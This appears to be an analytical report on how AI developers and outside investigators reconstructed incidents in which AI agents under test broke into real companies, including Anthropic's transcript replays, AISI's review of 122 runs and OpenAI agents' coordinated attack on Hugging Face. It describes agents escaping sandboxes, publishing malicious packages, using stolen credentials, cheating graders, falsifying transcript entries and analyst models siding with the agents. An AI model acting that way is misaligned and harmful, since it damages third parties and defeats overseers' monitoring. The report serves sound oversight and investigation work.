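It might seem that a developer could check the remainder by sampling it. The filter left 471.8 million transcripts unflagged. Suppose staff carefully read 10,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no incidents. If a fraction p of the remainder contains incidents, the chance of this result is

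(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

The largest p that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. That gives p ≈ 3/10,000, and

3/10,000 × 471,800,000 ≈ 141,500 incidents.

The sample couldn't rule out 141,500 undiscovered break-ins at Anthropic, though nobody thinks there are that many. The number's similarity to the number of runs in the July search is a coincidence. Staff would have to read 122 million more transcripts, about a quarter of the remainder, to rule out ten break-ins, and 95% of the remainder to rule out even one.

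Random sampling can estimate how common something is, but it is a poor way to find something that happened in seven runs out of hundreds of millions. Staff would do better to concentrate on the runs most likely to contain incidents, such as those from other Irregular exercises or those in which the target went offline. They could also compare the transcripts with network records, which would show a connection to an outside server even if the transcript didn't.

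A developer can measure the search's catch rate directly by planting incidents in the archive. It could edit transcripts of harmless runs so that the agent breaks into a real company, then count how many the search finds. If the search finds all of 59 varied examples, the developer can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of incidents like those (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). The result wouldn't cover kinds of incident that nobody thought to plant.

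False alarms also limit what a search can do. If Claude wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 harmless transcripts, it would still have produced about 920 false alarms from the 9.2 million transcripts, and people would have had to sort through them to find four incidents. Raising the threshold for flagging would reduce that work, but the search would miss more incidents.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale, and that companies have to report incidents only once they know about them. A company that never searches its archive therefore has less to report than one that does. Regulators could remove this advantage by requiring developers to search their evaluation transcripts regularly and to state which records they searched and how.

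### Replaying the runs with altered evidence

Anthropic learned what its models had done from the transcripts it found. In July, it explained the behavior by saying that Claude believed its real targets were simulated. It based this explanation mainly on the models' chain of thought.

The company used the stored transcripts to test that explanation by resampling. Staff changed something the model had just seen and let the same model continue from there. Sometimes they sampled only its next turn. For longer continuations, another Claude model made up the results of the original model's commands. A grading model then judged whether the original model still took the harmful action. If the model had attacked because it believed the target was simulated, evidence that the target was real should have made the attack less likely.

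| Model | What Anthropic changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the systems were real, just before it committed to the malicious package | Left its sandbox about 45% of the time, the same as without the change |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route |
| Research model | Replaced the real company's name with a fictional one | Stopped in 0% of replays, down from 5.5% |
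| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real | Stopped in 100% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a registration record showing that the company was years old | Acted against the company 67% of the time, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner stating that access was not permitted | Acted against the company 23% of the time, almost always only reading |
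| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | Did not touch the company's systems |

The Mythos 5 results were the strongest evidence against the July explanation. With the added signs, the model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it was no less likely to go ahead. In one replay, it described the package index as either real or a very complete simulation, and proceeded "regardless".

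Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each command result from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly written this about 1% of the time. It could recognise the evidence, but by that point in the run it was interpreting everything as part of the simulation.

Staff also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after it committed to the malicious package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that it might. By action 250 the figure had fallen to about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the package. The model acknowledged possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note the operators wouldn't read (27% of the time, compared with 13% in ordinary answers).

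These results led Anthropic to withdraw its July claim about what Claude believed. The company now calls the model's reasoning biased, which is a narrower claim than saying Mythos 5 knew the truth and lied. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and the line about a live host stopped the original attack, which would be odd if the model had been indifferent to real harm. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

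The timing of reminders also mattered. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three turns since. The other two models showed the same pattern. A rule given at the start of a run of thousands of actions may therefore have little effect by the time it is needed.

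Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the point where the model had stopped without prompting, letting each replay continue for up to ten actions. The model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. The original stop had made the model's record look much better in July, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. If each further ten actions gave the model an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.43). If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

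When asked, Opus 4.7 said in 89% of its answers that its target was a real company, so making the target look more real had no effect. It also said in 75% of answers that it was authorised, but when asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that nobody had. It had almost never brought up authorisation itself, though signs that access was forbidden did deter it.

Anthropic has studied the January incident in less depth. The early version of Opus 4.6 never said its environment was simulated. It treated the strangers' machines as part of the exercise and only briefly considered that they might not be. So the July explanation, which Anthropic had applied to all its incidents, doesn't fit either Opus model.

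The replays also suggest a simple precaution: testers should check before every evaluation that the agent is able to give up. When Anthropic gave the research model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model used it in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Opus 4.6 had also tried to stop, but its command was broken.

### What reasoning text and simulations can't settle

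Models don't always write down what influences them, so a chain of thought can omit the real cause of an action. Asking the model afterwards may not reveal it either. Anthropic found that the answers changed with the wording of the question.

Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal activity. At 234 points, Mythos 5 had described its environment as simulated. At 44 of them (19%), a tool that translates the activity into sentences suggested that the model was representing the environment as real. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence that the model had unspoken doubts.

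Replays don't depend on the model's honesty, but they start partway through a run. Seeing a history in which it has already behaved badly may encourage the model to continue. Replaying one model's transcript with another model is even harder to interpret. On the Mythos 5 transcript, the newer Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed every time. At a similar point in the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never declined, so anyone who had kept only one of the two transcripts would have reached the wrong conclusion about it.

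The simulation in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs avoids this problem because it started from the beginning, with an AI system simulating the internet and everyone on it. The rate was 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, and these two newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might act differently if people could get hurt, so the 31% rate may overstate the danger on the real internet. It could also understate the danger if the newer models behaved well in some runs because they suspected a test.

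The simulated tests don't rank the models consistently. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 performed worst in all of them, but its chart shows 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 59% for Mythos 5 in the test of escaping a sandbox. The AI system running the simulation also tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages don't predict how often such behaviour would happen in ordinary use.

### What outsiders have confirmed

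Nearly everything known about these four incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them. METR has an agreement to investigate them but had published no findings by early November 2026. Readers could easily mistake two other METR publications on Anthropic for that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the risk report and describes itself as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) notes that METR's 5 November report on the pace of Anthropic's research is also separate from the incident investigation.

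The PyPI incident has some outside confirmation because it left public traces. *The recent Anthropic security incident* (Hakan, 2026) reports that on 6 September, three days before Anthropic's full assessment, someone posting as Boyd on a chat server for people who track AI agents identified the malicious package as "mlflow-ui". Boyd thought he had written it up about a month earlier. Public traces can confirm that the package existed and when it appeared, but only the transcript contains the reasoning and failed attempts before it.

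### AISI's review of 122 runs

AISI instead found its own incident through security monitoring. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that on the morning of 28 July, the monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

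The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, so AISI took about three days to notice it, compared with about seven months for Anthropic's January incident. The alert came from network traffic, so it didn't depend on anyone reading transcripts or on what the agent wrote in them. Catching it was still partly luck, because AISI had no monitoring designed for this evaluation, and an agent that attacked the same project without using Tor might not have triggered the alert.

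AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise, using automated scanning and expert reading. With so few transcripts, it didn't need a filter that might discard the important ones. It catalogued 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in ten runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
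| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The other five models had no cases in 44 runs combined. By the same calculation as before, that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7% across the five, and the rate for any one of them could be higher.

The runs also weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. A reviewer who read each transcript separately could miss this connection, so a search for incidents should also look for accounts, files and addresses that appear in more than one run.

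Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so a false statement about being offline can't explain why they overstepped. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't explain every case.

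In October, AISI and Anthropic both published analyses that included replays of the worst run. AISI gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, like those a scaffold writes during compaction, but edited to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the rate of attacks didn't fall. When asked, the model often agreed that going ahead would be harmful, and then went ahead. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the same run, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

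AISI's result seems to conflict with the PyPI replays, in which a plain statement that the host was real stopped the original attack. The position of the statement may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the most recent command result, while AISI put its warning in a summary of earlier events, and a scope reminder had much less effect on Mythos 5 once it had taken a few turns. The two experiments also involved different attacks, so testing this explanation would require putting the same warning at different points in one transcript.

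The two organisations agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree on why newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the competing explanations as improved training and awareness of being tested. More replays of the same kind are unlikely to settle this, since a model that recognises a test could produce the same results as one that has learned to behave better. Records of the newer models' real work inside the companies would be more useful, because the consequences there are real.

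AISI's complete review covered only one exercise, and in August AISI was still auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. At the end of August, METR (2026) said it had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its own evaluations. Anthropic's July search was also an initial scan, and it missed the January break-in.

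## Reconstructing a large incident from incomplete records

AISI could review every run of its exercise because there were only 122. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents, many with transcripts millions of tokens long. No single organisation had a full record of it. Public knowledge of the attack comes from OpenAI's logs, Hugging Face's logs and an outside investigation, which only partly overlap.

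On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag. Many of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged messages through an internal software repository, mostly about ways to cheat. They already had a way to get the flags, but wrongly assumed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail them for using it. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, many of them trying to learn how the grader worked. They used login credentials left exposed online, ran commands on the company's servers from 11 July, and copied private data and code until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day.

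### What the outside investigators had

OpenAI let three outsiders, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and had two main sources of evidence.

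One record was a copy of the agents' message board with about 1.2 million entries. That number overstates how much the agents talked, because about 87% of the entries were pieces of files. Entries had to be short, so agents cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to share them. The rest of the entries included roughly 63,000 messages. The investigators identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them, but opened or ran far fewer.

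The other source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought. Even if each had only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need

1,300 × 750,000 ÷ 250 = 3,900,000 minutes, or 65,000 hours.

That is more than 30 years of full-time work, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI eventually let them process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to read the same amount of text in just over three minutes. They estimate that they used about $400,000 in free credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. By the earlier estimate, storing a million ordinary transcripts for ten years would cost about $4,800, so analysing the records of an incident this size costs far more than keeping them. An investigator with full access but no computing budget could not have done this work.

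### Tracing messages to measure coverage

The investigators needed to know how much of the agents' activity was in the transcripts. They could check this against the message board, which OpenAI had copied from a separate system. An agent must have written each message, so a complete set of transcripts would show every message being written.

They picked 100 messages at random from 7 to 13 July, leaving out pieces of files, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found only the agent responsible, usually because the transcript ended too early or had a gap. (The breakdown of these six adds up to seven, apparently because one message appears under two headings.) It could not trace the remaining message.

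The 99 messages with a known author indicate how many of the relevant agents were in the set, and the 93 indicate how much of those agents' activity survived. Wijk and colleagues conclude that their agents wrote "well over 95%" of the messages and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity. Both are reasonable best estimates, but with a sample of 100, the 95% confidence intervals are about 94.6% to nearly 100% for the first and 86% to 97% for the second.

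The method measures only activity that left a message on this board. OpenAI selected the final transcripts by searching for the board's address, so an agent that cheated alone, or communicated only through another channel, would probably be in neither source. The investigators found agents sharing files through outside services, though their scans suggested this was a small part of the communication.

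### How two more visits changed the account

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It invited the investigators back twice, and each time they had to revise their report substantially.

| Visit | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 board entries, later about 285 transcripts and the full board | No confident conclusions, because nobody had established how complete the data was |
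| 5–6 August | The same 285 transcripts and the full board | Estimated times for the agents' actions, and a finding that most of the attack was missing from the transcripts |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | Nearly complete coverage, the order of the agents' main projects, and the discovery of falsified entries |

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This is a sensible way to find dramatic moments, but it doesn't show what is missing. On 3 August the investigators asked for broader data. OpenAI preferred that the investigators continue with the transcripts they had and state the limitation, because collecting the rest would take much longer.

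Tracing messages to their authors then showed how serious the limitation was. Of 100 sampled messages, 15 concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. A more thorough search by OpenAI traced six. OpenAI also repeated the exercise with 2,000 messages, about 300 of them clearly about the attack, and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. By the time it reported this on 12 August, it had collected a fuller set of transcripts. The measurement probably helped to change OpenAI's mind, since a general warning that records may be incomplete is much easier to publish as a caveat than an estimate that 70% of the activity is missing.

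With the fuller set, the investigators could see which agent had written almost any message and which agents had acted on it. They learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the board, was an agent's name and not, as they had thought, a stage in one of the joint projects. That agent had taken over notes from an earlier one with the same task, then handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. If the investigators had kept their earlier reading, they would have missed the most important coordinator of the agents' attempts to cheat.

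The investigators also did not discover until their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. On the first visit, they looked for deception in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts. If 7% of transcripts contained falsified entries, as in the final set, a random sample of 20 would have included none of them about 23% of the time (0.93²⁰ ≈ 0.23). On the second visit, they searched all 285 transcripts, but for attempts to deceive humans, and these agents were trying to fool an automated grader. A report published after either of those visits would have omitted one of the investigation's most important findings, and readers would have had no reason to suspect the omission.

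### Missing times and lost activity

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for example in a web server's reply. Suppose an agent sees 14:00 at message 100 of its transcript and 14:30 at message 160. The estimated time of message 120 is

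14:00 + (20/60 × 30 minutes) = 14:10.

This assumes that every message took equally long. If one command before message 120 had taken 25 minutes, the true time would be nearly 14:27.

To test the method, the investigators hid known times and estimated them from the others. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. But known times tend to come in clusters, so the test mostly covers times that are easy to estimate. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for these were within a few minutes.

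Timing errors of minutes don't matter in a daily chronology, but they can change which agent appears to have had an idea first. Three agents seem to have falsified a command result before the agent whose method spread on the board. The investigators don't know why the earlier methods didn't catch on. One possible explanation is that the estimated times are wrong.

Some activity is missing from the records altogether because the agents' containers, the closed environments in which they ran, sometimes reset to an earlier state. Each reset wiped recent parts of the transcript and of the agent's memory. Two of the 100 traced messages came from an agent that had lost its memory this way. Its later reasoning shows that it found messages on the board under its own name that it did not remember sending. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3–4% of what agents did after finding the board.

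Other transcripts stop for unknown reasons. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all 11 that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed them. If so, nobody can tell from the transcripts how those agents would have used what they had found.

### Falsified entries

Agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. These entries show commands that never ran or outputs that the commands didn't produce. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some cases, including one by the agent that founded the message board.

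All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In one, the command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". A careful falsification would be much harder to notice, and the investigators can't rule one out. They argue that agents would probably have progressed from crude tests to perfect concealment in stages, and they saw no cases in between. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the transcripts whose reliability is in question. A tamper-evident archive would not have helped, because these entries were already false when the system recorded them.

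OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day, seems to contradict this finding. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that agents tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs, but says that no attempt it observed affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI means that no agent succeeded in changing an entry after it was logged. OpenAI should say which, because anyone relying on its monitors needs to know whether those monitors would have seen the real command.

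Agents could also have changed the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, since by 19 July they had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages earlier in the month. They think later changes are unlikely because the agents had little reason to make them, but they had no transcripts from the days when deletion would have been easiest.

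### A model nobody could question

The internal research model that ran about 95% of the attacking agents was unavailable. OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. Wijk and colleagues could therefore report what the agents wrote about their motives, but could not test whether those motives had actually caused their behaviour. Anthropic had tested its explanation of Mythos 5's behaviour by changing details in the stored transcript and running the model again.

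This makes it especially hard to tell whether the agents would have stopped under different circumstances. Many wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope, and one decided not to take part for that reason. Replays could have shown how often a model in the same position would refuse, and whether a plain warning would have made refusal more common.

Cutting off access to the model was a reasonable precaution in July, days after its agents had broken into two companies' systems, but it doesn't have to be permanent. OpenAI says it moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, so investigators could still run the replays on an isolated machine.

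### AI analysts that took the agents' side

Wijk and colleagues describe their AI analysts as "often-unreliable". One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages of reports, which were often hard to follow and didn't always emphasise the most important findings.

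More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private code projects and labelled it temporary diagnostics. The first AI analyst described this without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

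Two analysts running on the same model can share a bias, so their agreement is weak evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents, so the investigators were asking it to judge the conduct of its own copies and a closely related model. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

Some findings are affected more than others. A count such as "96 transcripts with falsified entries" is fairly safe as a minimum, because people can check the examples. Judgements of motive are less reliable. An analyst tagged the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it picked the grader for about 60% and solutions or transcripts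 for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate.

This uncertainty affects the main disagreement about why the attack happened. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated from outside OpenAI, conclude that the agents mostly wanted to understand the grader, while OpenAI describes them as trying to steal the solutions. Keeping answers off the internet would remove much of the motive if OpenAI is right, but if Wijk and colleagues are right, an agent might attack a company that holds no answers to learn how its work will be graded. People could read the relevant passages for a random 30 of those 100 agents in a few days, which would be a better basis for choosing between the two explanations than another analysis by the same model.

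The investigators could also have used another developer's model for part of the analysis, as Hugging Face did in its own investigation. Hugging Face used an open-weight model, which can run on any suitable machine, so the investigators could have done the same without the transcripts leaving OpenAI's offices.

### Who set the terms

OpenAI chose the period that the outside investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. The period began when a model first gained administrator access to the software repository and ended on the day of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. The investigators were not allowed to check whether the start date was right.

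The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models, instructions, events, reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and resembled questions METR had proposed in July for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. That was a fair question, though its answer could shift some responsibility from the model to the test. The agreement left out three of METR's other questions: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and plans to prevent a repeat.

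OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public report to 30, so the rest are paraphrased. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators could still say whether a redaction mattered to their conclusions.

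These terms fall well short of the broad access and control over findings that the researchers demand in their open letter. The company under investigation chose the period, had a say in the questions, supplied the data and edited the result. The investigators say they stand by their conclusions despite their wish not to deter other companies, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been blunter without that wish.

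METR, which took no payment besides the computing credits, nevertheless values the exercise highly. OpenAI gave outsiders access while its own inquiry was still under way, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and kept providing data after the investigators pointed out that the first set was inadequate. Companies had no obligation to do any of this, and METR wants them to do it again. Wijk and colleagues call it "an excellent precedent". That seems right for sharing data, because the public learned about the falsified transcripts as a result, but it would be a poor precedent for letting a company decide which questions an investigation may answer.

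### What OpenAI's own report added

The dates and exclusions mattered because they left out some of the most damaging facts. Only OpenAI had the records to reveal those facts, many of which it published.

OpenAI's report traces the first improvised message board to May, when agents in training left notes asking for files they couldn't reach. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a security tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the software repository as a message board. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' activity crashed the repository on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it over the next two days, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the message board's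 significance. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

The outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild, and OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps. They were also told that the rebuild had erased the earlier board. But according to OpenAI's report, the company preserved the old system's storage when it took the system offline. If the earlier messages are still there, someone could use them to establish how much of the July attack began in June.

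OpenAI could also compare the incident with its training records. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents had become more likely to probe parts of their environment that they weren't supposed to use, and in some cases the training had rewarded this. No transcript from July could have revealed this pattern, and it is probably the most useful finding for preventing a repeat.

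The company had results from every model it had run on ExploitGym as well. None had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, which means that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

This strongly supports the view that impossible tasks drove the agents to the board. But ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible, or at least 269. Either that estimate is too high or some recorded successes were not genuine. The second explanation is plausible because OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, not how the agent obtained it. Reading transcripts of the doubtful successes would settle this.

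Outsiders can't check some of OpenAI's more reassuring claims. One is that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI built that monitoring after it knew what to look for, and it has not published the test behind the claim. People who received the June alarm decided not to stop the run, so an earlier alert would help only if staff acted on it.

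### What Hugging Face's logs added

Hugging Face noticed the attack without help from OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion and that Hugging Face had used its own AI to detect and analyse the attack. The disclosure did not yet say whose agents were responsible.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions. The company recovered these from logs on an outside cloud machine that the agents had used as a base, and matched them with its own server logs. The agents had encrypted many of their files and commands, but the company deciphered most of them with open-weight models, mainly GLM-5.2.

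These records give a different picture of when the attack was at its height. Wijk and colleagues describe it winding down from 12 July, after many agents had stopped and the message board had become much quieter. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the number of actions per day:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping the sandbox and setting up remote control |
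| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers and network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, keeping access and cleaning up |

The fourth day had the second-highest number of actions. According to OpenAI, agents copied Hugging Face's private source code at about 00:50 on 13 July, almost a day after the main coordinators had stopped. The amount of discussion on the board was therefore a poor guide to the harm. An investigator who had only the agents' messages might have told Hugging Face that the worst was over while its source code was still at risk.

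The accounts agree closely on timing where they can be compared. Wijk and colleagues date the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials to about 09:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI dates it to 09:41. They put the first command that agents ran on Hugging Face's servers at about 16:00 on 11 July, and OpenAI puts it at 16:07. This agreement is good evidence for the estimated times, but it is not fully independent, because the outside investigators used both companies' timelines for some technical details. The accounts differ on how many credentials the agent found, with two in the outside report and 14 in OpenAI's.

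Transcripts can add to server records because an agent's reasoning shows whether it was trying to talk to anyone, while a server log shows only that it created something. OpenAI dates the first entry on the rebuilt repository's board to 16:01 on 8 July, but Wijk and colleagues put the main board's first message at about 23:00. They say the message's author had discovered how to create entries there seven hours earlier and had made several tests, so OpenAI's entry may well have been one of those tests.

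Neither company recognised the connection from its own records alone. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and alerted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response, and its investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026) highlights this episode in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*.

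The match depended on both companies having kept the exact credentials and account names. Victims could speed up such matches by sending AI developers hashes of stolen credentials as soon as they discover a break-in. A developer could compare these with hashes of the credentials in its agents' logs, without learning any credentials it didn't already have.

### What outsiders learned from a public wiki

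In the separate wiki incident, the outside researchers, led by the Nightingale Collective, worked from DSEwiki's public edit history, so they didn't need anyone's permission. They published their findings on 4 September, nine days after the two reports on Hugging Face. OpenAI had not made the episode public before then.

The edit history revealed an incident that neither OpenAI's technical report nor the outside investigation had revealed. The agreement with METR and Redwood had excluded the question of whether the attack on Hugging Face was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI researchers had told the investigators that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, but the investigators had no transcripts with which to follow this up.

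An edit history can contain the text and order of the agents' posts, but not their instructions, their private reasoning, or the commands they ran elsewhere. It also can't show what OpenAI's staff knew at the time. The researchers would need the company's logs to learn these things, and they had no contract under which to request them.

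## Evaluation records in lawsuits and official inquiries

Outsiders who have no contract with a developer can get its logs by suing it, because a court can order the company to hand them over. Some government bodies can also demand records. Both routes work only if the logs still exist and someone knows to ask for them.

### How a test record reaches a court

If an agent under test breaks into a real web shop and the shop's owner writes to the developer demanding compensation, US federal law requires the developer to preserve any records relevant to the dispute, even though the owner hasn't sued yet. The duty begins once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, so it may have started when the developer's staff discovered the break-in. The usual first step is a litigation hold, an instruction that suspends routine deletion. If the developer's servers erase transcripts after 90 days, someone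 has to turn that off, though the hold can't recover transcripts already erased.

Once the owner sues, both sides exchange evidence in a stage called discovery. Each side can request relevant material if the burden of producing it is proportionate to the needs of the case. The owner could ask for every transcript in which the agent reached the internet, but a judge would probably refuse a request for the developer's biology tests. The owner's lawyers can also question, under oath, a witness whom the developer chooses and prepares to speak for it. They may need to do this because they can rarely tell from log files alone what the tests were for.

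The developer will probably object that its transcripts contain trade secrets or dangerous material. A judge can address this with a protective order, which limits who may read the material and what they may do with it.

Privilege is a stronger objection because it can keep a document from the other side altogether. It covers confidential communications with lawyers to get or give legal advice, and a related rule protects material a party prepares for litigation. An evaluation the developer ran to decide whether to release a model is an ordinary business record, and sending a copy to a lawyer doesn't change that. A new analysis of the break-in, commissioned by the company's lawyers for its defence, may well be protected. The developer normally has to list withheld documents in a privilege log so that the other side can challenge its claims.

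Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties for losing electronic records. It applies if a company should have preserved the records, didn't take reasonable steps to do so, and can't replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order whatever is needed to cure that harm. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavourable, or decide the case against the company, only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Running a test again may not replace a lost transcript, because the new run can't show what the agent did in the old one.

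### What a test record can help to prove

A transcript of a model doing something dangerous proves that the behaviour was possible at the time. To prove that the developer knew about it, a plaintiff also needs evidence that someone read the transcript, such as a reviewer's comment. Anthropic, for example, had the transcript of its January 2026 incident for about seven months before anyone recognised what it showed. An unread transcript can still support a negligence claim, which may depend on what a careful company would have known.

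Logs can also help show whether a developer rushed its tests. They record when each run started and finished, which checkpoint the testers used and how many attempts the model made. But a week of automated testing on thousands of machines may cover more than a month of manual testing would, so the dates alone are weak evidence of rushing. The developer's original test plan and its logs for earlier models would show how much testing it normally considered enough.

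To show that a model's behaviour changed between testing and release, a plaintiff needs records that identify the exact weights, filters and system prompt at both times. The product's name isn't enough. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year, all under the same name.

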